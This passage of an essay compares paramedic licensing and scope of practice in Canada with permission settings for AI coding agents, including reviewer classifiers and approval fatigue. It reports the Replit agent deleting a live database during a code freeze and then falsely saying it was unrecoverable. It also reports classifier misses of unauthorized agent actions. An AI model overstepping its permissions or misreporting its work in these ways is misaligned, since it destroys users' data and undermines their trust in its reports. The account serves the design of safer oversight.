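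Some endorsements last only as long as a research project. If the provincial ambulance corporation approves the project, the board may endorse paramedics to perform an act the project involves. An AI agent's experimental permissions could likewise expire when a trial ends, so nobody has to remember to remove them.

### What physicians still decide

ACPs may give a drug outside their listed classes if they first consult a "medical oversight advisor", a physician designated by their employer, who advises giving it. A phone call can therefore widen what an ACP may do for a particular patient, whereas in Ontario a physician taking a patch call cannot authorize a paramedic to go beyond their scope. PCPs in British Columbia have a narrower version of this power. They need an endorsement and may use the power only while moving a patient between facilities, and the drug must also fit a treatment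 plan from the patient's physician at the first facility.

This exception is safer than letting anyone with a persuasive reason widen a paramedic's scope, because the B.C. government specifies beforehand who may approve it and limits it to drugs. An agent's permission tier could include a similar exception, such as letting a designated manager, but not the customer, approve an unusual refund.

### Legal scope and operational scope

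Employers can limit paramedics to part of what their licence allows. The EMA Licensing Board's *EMALB Position Statement on Operational vs. Legal Scope of Practice* uses "legal scope" for the full list of services in the regulation and "operational scope" for the part an employer lets its staff use. An employer may restrict someone with an ACP licence to PCP work. The board reasons that a paramedic may be legally able to do a procedure in a setting where the employer cannot support it or deal with complications. Paramedics who exceed their operational scope without the employer's knowledge and consent may breach the profession's code of ethics, even if the act is legal.

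An employer cannot widen the legal scope. British Columbia Emergency Health Services (BCEHS), which runs the public ambulance service, published new clinical guidelines in 2023. The board's chair responded in *EMALB Position Statement on BCEHS Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Sinden, 2023) that the guidelines could not override the regulation. Paramedics also had to complete board-recognized training before using new skills or technologies, and employers could require further training.

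A dispute over blood pressure monitors shows how this arrangement can go wrong. Paramedics at every licence level had used the electronic monitors for years. In April 2023, Clifford (2023), in *Non-invasive Blood Pressure (NIBP)*, told members of the paramedics' union that EMRs and PCPs could not use them until they completed board-recognized training. According to the union, the employer, BCEHS, had not submitted any training for recognition and had declined the board's suggested way of recognizing it. Members therefore risked violating their licences by using the monitors as they routinely had. This is the union's account. Both the board and the union thought the solution was simple, but neither could impose it on BCEHS.

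### A wider scope, and five years to train for it

In 2021 the province announced a wider scope for every category, which Sinden called a larger step than all the changes of the previous three decades (B.C. government, 2021). The new rules took effect on September 28, 2022. For example, EMRs could give epinephrine for severe allergic reactions, and PCPs could seek endorsements for opioid pain relief and corticosteroids.

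Existing licence holders could not start using the new acts that day. Under the B.C. government's *Transitional Provisions* (2022), they first had to send the board evidence of training, an examination or both, and wait for the board to accept it. The EMA Licensing Board (2024) confirmed each acceptance with a revised licence letter. BCEHS also warned its staff that it might not be able to change their operational scope as soon as their legal scope widened.

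The deadline for this training has moved repeatedly:

- The 2022 rules gave licence holders two years, until September 2024.
- In July 2024, an order in the B.C. Gazette's *B.C. Reg. 243/2024* (2024) changed the deadline to September 23, 2025.
- On September 22, 2025, one day before that deadline, a new section 8.1 of the main regulation took effect, as the B.C. government's *"Point in Time" Regulation Content* records. The order that added it also repealed the 2022 amending regulation, according to the B.C. Gazette's *Cumulative Index* (2025).
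- Columbia, a school that sells the training, gives the current deadline as September 2027 in Columbia's *PCP Scope Update*.

In late 2026, the wider scope is law but the transition is unfinished. To keep their basic licence past the deadline, paramedics must train for the new acts it covers. Endorsements remain optional, and the B.C. government's *Endorsement Applications* (2026) still invited applications in March. Columbia's PCP update course takes 20 hours, 12 of them online, and costs $425. JIBC's *Paramedicine & Health Sciences* page advertised another, with classes in September 2026.

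Early progress was uneven. By May 2024, 671 EMRs and 104 CCPs at BCEHS had finished their training, according to the B.C. government's *Province transformed ambulance system, record number of people supported*. In January 2025, the province had 4,066 licensed EMRs and 136 licensed CCPs. This suggests that most CCPs but only about one in six EMRs had finished the training, although many EMRs work for other employers and may have trained elsewhere.

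This is far slower than Ontario's 2019 revision of its directives, but that revision mostly covered acts that services already used, while British Columbia was adding acts that thousands of people had never performed. British Columbia's rule that adding an act to the list does not automatically authorize every licence holder to perform it is a good one for agents too. If a company adds a database tool to a permission tier, each agent in that tier should pass a test with the tool before it can use it.

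### Keeping a licence

A licence lasts five years, or three for first responders. Everyone except first responders and holders of short-term licences must also show each year that they have kept up their skills. The B.C. government requires 20 continuing education credits and 20 patient contacts, in which the paramedic fully assessed or directly cared for someone. Extra credits can replace contacts one for one, so a paramedic with 40 credits could meet the requirement without any patient contacts.

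Paramedics report their own credits and contacts on a website and keep supporting documents for at least three years in case the director, a ministry official, asks for them. If the director finds that a paramedic fell short, the director may require a written examination, which the paramedic can attempt once. A paramedic who fails it may have to take a practical examination, with up to three attempts, and failing a practical examination could lead to new conditions on their licence. In Ontario, by contrast, base hospital staff examine the records of actual calls.

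PCPs in British Columbia used to need an endorsement to start IVs. From April 2011, those who held it had to start at least 15 lines successfully in each of the next five years, then three a year. They had to report the date, the number of attempts and the catheter size. The province repealed this rule in September 2012, after only one annual reporting deadline. Counting the use of each skill is a better guide to competence than counting patients, but it creates far more paperwork. An agent's software can record every tool call automatically, so the same rule would take much less work to apply.

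### Alberta, Saskatchewan and Manitoba

In British Columbia, the government licenses paramedics. Ministry of Health employees issue the licences, review training programs and manage complaint files for the board. In Alberta and Saskatchewan, each province has a professional college that registers paramedics, sets their standards and can discipline them. Paramedics answer to the college for their own practice.

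Medical directors in both provinces can still influence what a paramedic does at work, but unlike in Ontario, they are not the source of the paramedic's authority. They typically approve the treatment protocols that a service's paramedics follow, advise on difficult cases and help review care. A paramedic who falls out with one service's medical director might lose the job but would still be registered, unless the college also acted.

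The college's rules do not settle everything a paramedic may do at work. In Saskatchewan, for example, the employer chooses which drugs ACPs use. The Saskatchewan College of Paramedics has also written a guide to the principles of scope of practice for EMRs and paramedics, which it announced in its *Latest News*.

Manitoba makes the employer's limits more explicit. Paramedics there also register with a college, which makes them eligible for the work, but a provincial work-scope policy determines how much of their scope they can use on the job and requires extra training for some acts. This resembles British Columbia's operational scope, except that a single policy applies across the province instead of each employer setting its own limits.

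### A central licence, a local grant, or both?

The main advantage of a central licence is mobility. British Columbia's board may license a paramedic from another province who has an equivalent authorization and is in good standing there. If the qualifications differ, the board can require training or examinations only on the subjects that were not equivalent. The province also has a collective licence for Washington State ambulance crews who bring patients across the border, provided they do only what their own state allows and work under the supervision it requires.

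JIBC's *Curriculum expanded in response to B.C. Health Ministry's changes to paramedic scope* claims that graduates can work across Canada because the wider scope brings the province closer to national standards. JIBC has an interest in making this claim and gives no figures on how many graduates move. The benefit within the province is more certain, since a paramedic can go from the public ambulance service to an industrial site without needing a new physician's authorization.

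A central licence should also make the rules more consistent. Everyone in a category starts with the same list, and anyone can look up a paramedic's endorsements, restrictions and suspensions in a free public register. Ontario's regions, by contrast, differed in how they enforced even a shared standard such as the 90-day rule.

The argument for granting authority locally is that the person who grants it knows the service and can watch the work. An Ontario medical director can see how a paramedic treated actual patients and withdraw authority the same day. British Columbia's board mostly sees credits and contacts that paramedics report themselves. These differences in design are not evidence that patients do better in either province.

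Every western province described here uses both layers to some extent. A paramedic may perform an act only if the licence or registration covers it and the employer allows it. Similarly, an outside certifier could set the widest permissions an AI agent may have at any company, and each company using the agent could narrow them to suit its own systems. The certifier could test for faults that would matter to every customer. The company would know which of its files are sensitive and could read the agent's logs.

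With two layers, either can delay the other, as happened with the blood pressure monitors. A certifier for agents could avoid this by accepting test results from any competent party, including the developer or another customer, so that one company's inaction would not block everyone else.

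## The OPALS studies: did wider scope help patients?

The Ontario Prehospital Advanced Life Support (OPALS) studies are probably the best Canadian evidence on whether adding acts to paramedics' scope helps patients. They measured how patients did after Ontario gave about 400 paramedics a wider scope in the late 1990s. Deaths fell among patients who were struggling to breathe. Survival did not improve after cardiac arrest or major injury, and it fell among injured patients who were barely conscious. The studies also covered patients with chest pain.

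### How the comparison worked

*The OPALS Major Trauma Study* (Stiell, Nesbitt and colleagues, 2008) compared patients in 17 Ontario cities before and after the change. In the first phase, firefighters arrived first and PCPs followed, with basic treatments such as oxygen and dressings. The province then trained experienced paramedics to the advanced level, at an estimated cost of $15.8 million. They learned to place a breathing tube in the windpipe (intubation), start IV lines, and give drugs and fluids through them. Training took 24 weeks, half of it in the field under supervision. The paramedics then had 6 to 36 months to practise before the second phase began.

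A city could enter that phase only if its paramedics reached 95% of cardiac arrest patients, arrived within 11 minutes in 80% of cases and intubated successfully in 90%. The researchers excluded three of the original 20 communities because they fell short. The results therefore come from places where paramedics had already shown they could do the work.

The second phase included patients even if only a basic crew treated them. An advanced crew attended 72% of the trauma patients and 57% of those with breathing distress. Including the other patients dilutes the measured effect of the new treatments, but it is the right comparison for a government deciding whether to pay for a program, because no program reaches everyone.

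A before-and-after design is weak because other things also change between phases. In the second phase, the trauma patients were almost three years older on average, fewer had been in car crashes, and more went to a specialized hospital unit such as intensive care. Researchers can adjust only for differences they have recorded. The cities started at different times, which makes a single event less likely to explain a result.

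Randomly assigning patients to basic or advanced care would have dealt with most of this. Stiell and colleagues ruled it out because the paramedics thought it unethical to withhold potentially life-saving procedures at random, an objection based on the assumption that the procedures save lives.

### What happened to patients

The main outcome was whether patients left hospital alive. The 95% confidence intervals give the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

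| Condition | Patients | Survival before | Survival after | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest | 5,638 | 5.0% | 5.1% | Adjusted odds of survival 1.1 times as high (0.8 to 1.5) |
| Breathing distress | 8,138 | 85.7% | 87.6% | 1.9 points higher (0.4 to 3.4 higher) |
| Major trauma | 2,867 | 81.8% | 81.1% | 0.7 points lower (3.6 lower to 2.2 higher) |

The cardiac arrest results appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2004. The cities already had rapid defibrillation programs, so the study measured what advanced care added to them. More patients survived to be admitted to hospital (14.6%, up from 10.9%), but almost the same share left alive. Poor technique is unlikely to explain the lack of improvement in survival to discharge, because the paramedics intubated successfully in 93.7% of cases. Patients who received CPR from a bystander had 3.7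 times the odds of survival, which suggests that the first few minutes matter more than the advanced care that follows.

Researchers in Norway later tested one of these acts in a randomized trial, despite the ethical worry. *Intravenous drug administration during out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (2009) compared advanced care with and without IV drugs. The results were similar to Ontario's. The drugs improved short-term survival but did not significantly increase the number of patients who left hospital alive.

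The one clear gain was among patients with breathing distress. *Advanced life support for out-of-hospital respiratory distress* (Stiell, Spaite and colleagues, 2007) found about 19 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. NEJM Clinician, which summarizes research for physicians, noted that this fell just short of the 20 per 1,000 the researchers had defined beforehand as clinically important. The shortfall hardly matters, because the confidence interval easily includes 20.

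The cause of the gain is less certain. Paramedics intubated only 1.4% of patients in the second phase, so even if every intubation had saved someone who would otherwise have died, intubation could explain only 1.4 of the 1.9 points. They gave IV drugs to 15% of patients, while the share who received drugs to relieve symptoms rose from 16% to 59%. These were mostly inhaled salbutamol, which opens the airways, and nitroglycerin, which dissolves under the tongue. Neither requires a breathing tube or an IV line, and Ontario now lets PCPs give both.

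The Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's *Advanced paramedic care for respiratory distress saves lives* (2007) has a confident title but acknowledges that inhalers and oral drugs may have influenced the result. The study is reasonable evidence for the whole package that Ontario funded, but weak evidence for intubation. Paramedics with less training might have achieved much of the same benefit.

In the trauma study, survivors were no less disabled after the change, either when they left hospital or six months later. However, the study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Its confidence interval includes a gain of 1.9 points, the same as the gain for patients with breathing distress.

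### Why some trauma patients may have done worse

The most worrying result was a fall in survival, from 60.0% to 50.9%, among trauma patients who scored below 9 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness from 3 to 15.

Delay is one possible reason, since a crew that stops to place lines and tubes postpones surgery for a patient who is bleeding internally. But the delays seem too short to explain a nine-point drop, unless they were much longer for the least conscious patients. The median time on scene rose from 15.0 to 16.8 minutes. The median time from dispatch to arrival at hospital rose by 4.5 minutes, partly because ambulances took longer to reach patients and to drive them to hospital.

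Intubation is a stronger candidate. A tube can end up in the gullet instead of the windpipe, and a long attempt can starve the patient of oxygen. The paramedics who did so well at intubating patients in cardiac arrest succeeded with only 71.8% of the trauma patients they tried to intubate. Injured patients may gag or clench their jaws, unlike patients in cardiac arrest. After adjusting for age, injuries, consciousness and blood pressure, Stiell and colleagues found that the odds of death were 2.8 times as high for patients whom paramedics intubated at the scene (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 5.0).

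That figure probably overstates the harm, since paramedics tend to intubate patients who look as if they are dying, and a few recorded measurements cannot fully capture how ill someone looks. It is also hard to blame intubation for the whole drop. Paramedics intubated 102 trauma patients, and 67 of them died. A nine-point drop among the 320 least conscious patients in the second phase is about 29 extra deaths. Intubation would have had to cause more than four in ten of the deaths among intubated patients to explain all 29, though failed attempts may also have done some harm.

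Chance may also have played a part. The researchers chose the types of subgroup in advance, but they made more than 30 comparisons between the two phases, and at the usual threshold one or two would look significant by chance. A separate test, apparently of whether the effect of advanced care differed by level of consciousness, was not significant (p = 0.19). The result justifies re-examining intubation, as Stiell and colleagues called for, but it does not establish that the wider scope killed patients.

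Later research has not settled whether advanced care helps trauma patients. *Advanced Life Support vs. Basic Life Support for Patients With Trauma*, a 2021 meta-analysis, found no significant difference in deaths across two controlled trials, one of which was presumably OPALS. In eight observational studies, the odds of death were 56% higher with advanced care. Dispatchers often send advanced crews to the sickest patients, which could produce this gap even if the care did no harm.

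### What has changed since

The trauma data end in 2002, and critics can fairly object that paramedicine has changed since. The OPALS paramedics had completed a ten-month college program before their 24 weeks of advanced training. ACPs in Ontario now complete a two-year PCP diploma and then a third year of college, according to *Reformulations of practice* (Mausz, Donovan and colleagues, 2016). PCPs can also do more than they could then, so moving from PCP to ACP adds less. OPALS took place in cities, and Stiell and colleagues warned against applying their findings to rural trauma. A crew an hour from the nearest hospital may have to manage an airway that a city crew could leave to the emergency department.

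Paramedics can also use a supraglottic airway instead of intubating. This device sits above the vocal cords and is often easier and faster to insert. Its use in cardiac arrest has increased, according to *Advanced Airway Device Use Order During Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2026). *Supraglottic airway versus endotracheal intubation in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (2026) pooled 13 studies of 246,659 patients and found no difference in survival to discharge between the two methods (risk ratio 0.96, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.12). In the observational studies, intubated patients were more likely to regain a heartbeat, but in the randomized trials the difference was in the opposite direction. This disagreement is another reason to be cautious about results from any study without random assignment, including OPALS.

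*A Critical Review on Misleading Evidence in Cardiac Arrest Trials* (2026) defends intubation by skilled crews. It notes that the two large trials of the simpler devices enrolled more than 12,000 patients in total, but many had collapsed with nobody watching and few had received CPR from a bystander. Many had probably suffered severe brain damage before the ambulance arrived, so no airway device could have helped them. The same could be true of OPALS, in which about 95% of cardiac arrest patients died in both phases. Intubation might therefore help a minority of patients without noticeably changing the average result. If so, the evidence supports permitting it for those patients, once someone can identify them, but not for cardiac arrest in general.

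### How often paramedics intubate, and how well

Intubation takes practice, and most Canadian paramedics who are allowed to do it get very little. In *Paramedic Endotracheal Intubation Success Rates*, Carter, Jensen and colleagues (2022) counted 674 intubation cases in Nova Scotia in the year before a 2009 training course. About 395 paramedics in the province were permitted to intubate, so they averaged fewer than two cases each that year. At Ornge, Ontario's air ambulance service, paramedics took part in little more than one advanced airway case a year between 2016 and 2021.

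Other advanced acts are rarer still. Eby, Gaunt and colleagues, in *Frequency of Performance of Potentially Life Threatening Delegated Medical Acts*, reviewed 13,424 calls that ACPs in southwestern Ontario attended between 2011 and 2013. An average ACP there would intubate through the nose about once every five years, perform cardioversion once every 46 years and needle thoracostomy once every 58 years. An ACP could therefore meet Ontario's annual minimum of ten patients without performing any of these acts.

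Eby and colleagues questioned the merit of training people for acts they will probably never perform. But rarity alone is a weak reason to withdraw a permission. Air trapped in the chest can kill within minutes, so a needle to release it might be worth carrying even if most paramedics never use it. The stronger concern is that a paramedic who has not performed an act for years may do it badly.

Success rates give some support to that concern. ACPs in Ottawa succeeded in 82.1% of intubations over 25 months, down from 90.7% in an earlier study. *One-Year Review in Cardiac Arrest* (2023) describes guidelines that would reserve intubation during cardiac arrest for rescuers who succeed within two attempts more than 95% of the time.

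The type of experience seems to matter. Mausz and colleagues put 30 Ontario ACPs through simulated airway emergencies and found no relationship between their years of advanced practice and the quality of their care or the number of errors they made. Some knowingly left a tube in the gullet and tried to slide a second one past it. The proposed explanation is that paramedics often work without expert feedback, so they can repeat a bad habit for years without learning that it is bad. This is plausible, though the sample was small.

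Recent practice at the procedure itself is a somewhat better guide. In ambulance records from Victoria, Australia, covering 14,857 patients between 2008 and 2014, paramedics who had attempted more intubations in the previous three years were slightly more likely to succeed. But among patients in cardiac arrest, the paramedic's intubation experience was not associated with survival.

Training can raise intubation success rates quickly. In Nova Scotia, the rate rose from 68% to 75% after a ten-hour course on technique and judgment, and the improvement lasted for the following year. At Ornge, first-attempt success rose from 60% to 86% after the service introduced video-guided equipment, standard procedures and more training. But the share of patients intubated on the first attempt without a dangerous drop in oxygen or blood pressure rose only from 45% to 55%. That increase could have been chance,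 so it is unclear whether the higher success rate made the procedure safer.

Saskatchewan now tries to provide the missing feedback. The Saskatchewan Health Authority's *EMS Advanced Airway Management Audit Work Standard 2.0* (2026) requires the authority's own ambulance services to send in the record of every advanced airway attempt. Reviewers then give paramedics constructive feedback and collect data.

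The way a permission is written can also make an act harder to do well. Some services let paramedics intubate but withhold the sedatives and paralyzing drugs that make it easier. In a 2025 study in *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, the first attempt was more likely to succeed with a paralyzing drug than with no medication. Lacy, a physician commenting on the study, argued that services should either provide the drugs or ask paramedics to use a supraglottic airway instead. The argument is sensible, but the study did not examine whether the patients needed to be intubated. Paralyzing drugs also stop a patient from breathing, which makes a failed attempt more dangerous.

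### Competence at an act and benefit from permitting it

Carter and colleagues concluded that their course appeared to have improved "patient outcomes", although they had no access to hospital records and did not know whether more patients survived. They had shown that paramedics placed more tubes successfully, but this did not establish whether those patients needed the tubes.

A permission can fail to help even when the people who hold it are competent. The act may not work, or it may work only for a rare kind of patient. People may use it when something simpler would do, or it may delay something more important. A skills test detects none of these problems. After the same package of acts was introduced, fewer patients with breathing distress died, but trauma patients showed no measurable gain, so a good result for one use does not justify another. Each added permission therefore needs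 its own test of outcomes, in the situations where people will use it.

Similarly, if a shop's AI agent passes a test in which it issues refunds accurately, the shop still does not know whether letting it issue refunds will leave customers better off. The agent might refund people who wanted a replacement, or staff might stop noticing that one product keeps breaking. To find out, the shop could let the agent issue refunds for a randomly chosen half of requests, have it pass the other half to staff, and compare complaints, losses and repeat problems between the two groups. The OPALS researchers felt they could not use random assignment, but the shop can, because few people would think it unethical to withhold a refund tool.

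The shop should keep everything else the same across the groups. If the agent with the refund tool also received better instructions, it would be hard to tell which change caused any improvement. The fall in deaths from breathing distress is hard to interpret for the same reason, because the use of inhalers rose at the same time.

Rare harms are the hardest to detect. With 2,867 patients, the trauma study could reliably detect only a change in survival of about 3.8 percentage points or more. If the refund tool doubled serious errors from one to two in every 1,000 requests, the shop would need more than 20,000 requests in each group to have a good chance of noticing. Where a single error could do serious harm, it would be safer to keep requiring human approval while collecting the data.

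## Coding agents: permissions set by the user

Coding agents write, test and sometimes deploy software, and the person using one usually decides what it may do without asking. A paramedic gets authority from a physician or a regulator, but a programmer can widen a coding agent's permissions in seconds without testing anything. Anthropic and OpenAI first had their widely used coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, ask the user before risky actions. Both companies found that people tire of answering, and both now offer a second AI model that reviews the requests instead.

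### What the settings control

Codex has one setting for what the agent is able to do and another for when it must ask for approval. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* calls the first the sandbox mode. A sandbox is a set of restrictions that the computer's operating system enforces on the agent's commands. In read-only mode, Codex can inspect files but not change them. In workspace-write mode, it can also edit files and run commands in the project folder, with network access off unless the user turns it on. Full access removes the sandbox.

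The second setting, the approval policy, determines whether Codex asks for approval before running any command outside a trusted set, only when it needs to go beyond the sandbox, or never. A user can therefore let Codex run unattended while restricting it to reading files, much as an EMR working alone is still restricted to a limited scope of practice.

Claude Code combines these choices into permission modes. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six:

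- **Manual** lets the agent read files and asks before most other actions.
- **Accept edits** also lets it edit files and run common file commands in the project folder.
- **Plan** lets it explore the code and write a plan, but blocks edits until the user approves the plan.
- **Auto** has a second model, called a classifier, review actions in place of the user.
- **Don't ask** refuses anything the user hasn't approved in advance, which suits unattended scripts.
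- **Bypass permissions** runs almost everything unchecked, and Anthropic recommends it only on an isolated machine.

Users can add rules for particular tools or commands. An allow rule can let the agent run the project's tests without asking, and an ask rule makes it request approval first. A deny rule blocks an action in every mode, including bypass.

Users choose a coding agent's permissions within any limits their employer sets. For example, an administrator can turn off the auto and bypass modes for a whole organization, and OpenAI requires its own staff to run Codex inside the sandbox.

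### Fixing a bug and deploying the fix

Suppose an online shop is charging the wrong tax. To fix this, an agent has to edit the code, run the tests, push the change to the team's code repository, and deploy it to the live site. Every setting lets the agent read the code. The table shows what happens at each later step if the user has added no rules.

| Setting | Edit the code | Run the tests | Push the fix | Deploy it |
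|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual | Asks | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Claude Code, Accept edits | Runs | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Claude Code, Auto | Runs | Classifier decides | Classifier decides, normally yes | Blocked by default |
| Claude Code, Bypass | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Codex, read-only | Asks | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Codex, workspace-write | Runs | Runs without network access | Asks | Asks |
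| Codex, workspace-write with Auto-review | Runs | Runs without network access | Reviewer model decides | Reviewer model decides |
| Codex, full access | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |

Tests execute code, so Claude Code's Manual mode requires the user's approval before running them. Codex runs them without approval because its sandbox limits the damage they could do. Claude Code also has an optional sandbox, which reduced permission prompts by 84%, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*.

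By default, Claude Code's auto mode blocks production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage, and merges of code that no human has approved. A user can lift many of these blocks in conversation, but Anthropic requires the approval to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. Each approval normally covers one action, so it is closer to an Ontario patch than to a wider permission tier.

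At some companies, any code pushed to the main branch, the official copy of the code, is deployed automatically. Auto mode normally allows a push to that branch, so the fix could go live without a separate deployment step. These companies could add an ask rule for pushes or have the repository require a colleague's review.

### How users change the settings over time

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code sessions with a tool that classifies usage without letting researchers read the conversations. Among people who signed up since September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval for all actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

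Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work an agent does before it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action beforehand to watching the agent and stepping in.

That is plausible, but watching does not replace approval for every kind of action. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). An interruption also comes too late to stop an action that takes a second, such as deleting a database.

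Improvements in the agents seem to explain only part of why users gave them more freedom. Within Anthropic, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. That suggests staff were responding partly to real improvement. But across all users, the longest uninterrupted turns grew smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October and January. If better models alone had caused this, the length should have jumped with each release. Anthropic lists growing trust among the likely reasons, along with more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product.

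The rise in automatic approval may also reflect who keeps using the product. Some of the heavy users who reach 750 sessions within a few months may have been permissive from the start. Claude Code asked about each action by default at the time, so others may just have been changing a setting they never liked.

The study also sampled 998,481 tool calls that other companies' agents made through Anthropic's public interface. About 73% appeared to have some human involvement, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Deploying bug fixes to live web applications was among the riskier groups of actions, with a risk score of 3.6 on a ten-point scale. Claude assigned these scores, and Anthropic could not tell which actions were simulations.

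### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term approval fatigue for when people get so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Early in 2026, the company reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most permission requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. To test whether people would notice a harmful request, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

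Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with fatigue, although testers who approved prompts quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50. Even early in a session, testers approved more than four in five of the dangerous commands, so fatigue cannot be the main reason they missed them. They were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and some may not have understood the commands. People protecting their own files would probably do better, though it is hard to say by how much.

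Many users also turn off some or all of the prompts. In the same article, Anthropic reported that 62% of users had used bypass mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a kind of shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. OpenAI noticed similar behaviour. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes users who responded to frequent prompts by switching to full access, writing very broad allow rules, or approving commands they did not fully understand. A setting with too many prompts can therefore be less safe than one with fewer.

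Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent submitted for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) may help explain the difference. In about 400,000 sessions, users made roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Users may reject more plans because plans concern the part of the work they have opinions about. A user who rejects a plan may just prefer another approach, though, rather than having spotted a danger.

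### A second model as the reviewer

Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026, and by late November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan. Organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law still start in Manual mode. In Codex, Auto-review was still optional in the mid-2026 documentation. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox stays the same.

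The two companies give their reviewers different information. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations because they might lead the classifier to approve something harmful, and tool results because they could contain hostile instructions. OpenAI's reviewer also receives the agent's visible updates and relevant tool results, and can look up missing context. In Anthropic's tests, adding this material made its classifier worse at catching unauthorized actions. With less information, though, the classifier cannot always determine where the agent got a detail, such as the name of a job the agent is trying to cancel.

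When either reviewer refuses an action, the agent receives the refusal and looks for a safer method instead of stopping. After three refusals in a row or twenty in total, Claude Code normally goes back to asking the user. Codex ends the turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate how few decisions then reach a person. Out of 10,000 actions in an internal snapshot, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found another way four times and asked the user three times, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. Cursor, a third company, has also made automated review the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and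 that about 7% of chats involve an interruption.

Interrupting the user less often is useful only if the classifier still catches the actions that matter. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which its agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, such as by trying to delete something without authorization. The classifier missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. For example, it could treat a request to tidy up a piece of work as permission to overwrite the work's history.

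Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and a model graded the sessions, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment with testers.

Willison (2026), a software developer, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that automated review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But Willison points to the 11% of dangerous commands that the classifier let through, wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about hostile instructions, and would rather keep harmful tools and data out of an agent's reach. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems personally. For the shop, that means reading the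 request to deploy the tax fix even if auto mode handled everything before it.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, a coding agent deleted a live database after its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. The user, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was making an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes software from plain-language instructions. Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

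Lemkin had declared a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. He had also told the agent not to change code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). SaaStr counted eleven warnings in capital letters.

After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that nobody could restore the database, which TechTarget reported was false. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described how to return an app and its database to an earlier state, and according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, Replit recovered the data. SFist (2025) reports that the agent also explained its behaviour by saying it had "panicked". That explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because the agent had just been wrong about the recovery.

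The missing control was a separate permission for the live database. Replit used one database for previews, testing and the live app, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. Permission to work on the app therefore included permission to delete its customers' data. SaaStr acknowledged that it had never imagined the databases were the same, so Lemkin did not know he had granted this permission and could not sensibly have withheld it.

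The freeze was an instruction that he mistook for a limit. It was text in a conversation, which the model received as input along with everything else. The surrounding program did not reject database commands during the freeze. Repeating an instruction in capitals may make a model more likely to follow it, but it doesn't remove the model's access.

Replit responded by giving apps a separate development database by default, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. With that setup, the same command run during development would have destroyed test data instead of live data. If the agent needed to look at live data, a read-only login would have been enough. A confirmation prompt before the deletion might also have helped, but the experiment with testers gives little reason to rely on one.

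Claude Code's auto mode now enforces some instructions that users write in the conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction. But Claude Code does not save the instruction as a rule, and it can lose the message when it shortens a long conversation. Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee. A limit set in the database is broader than a deny rule because it covers every command that uses the agent's login.

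Paramedics follow instructions that nothing physically enforces, partly because they can lose their authorization if they don't. An agent faces no comparable loss. Paramedicine also has limits that don't depend on compliance. An ACP can't give a drug that isn't in the ambulance, just as an agent can't get into the live database without a login.

### Habit and tested competence

An Ontario paramedic's permissions widen only after a medical director's program has evaluated the paramedic, whereas users often widen a coding agent's permissions because they are tired of approval prompts or have had no trouble so far. The user who judges whether the wider permissions are safe also benefits from the faster work.

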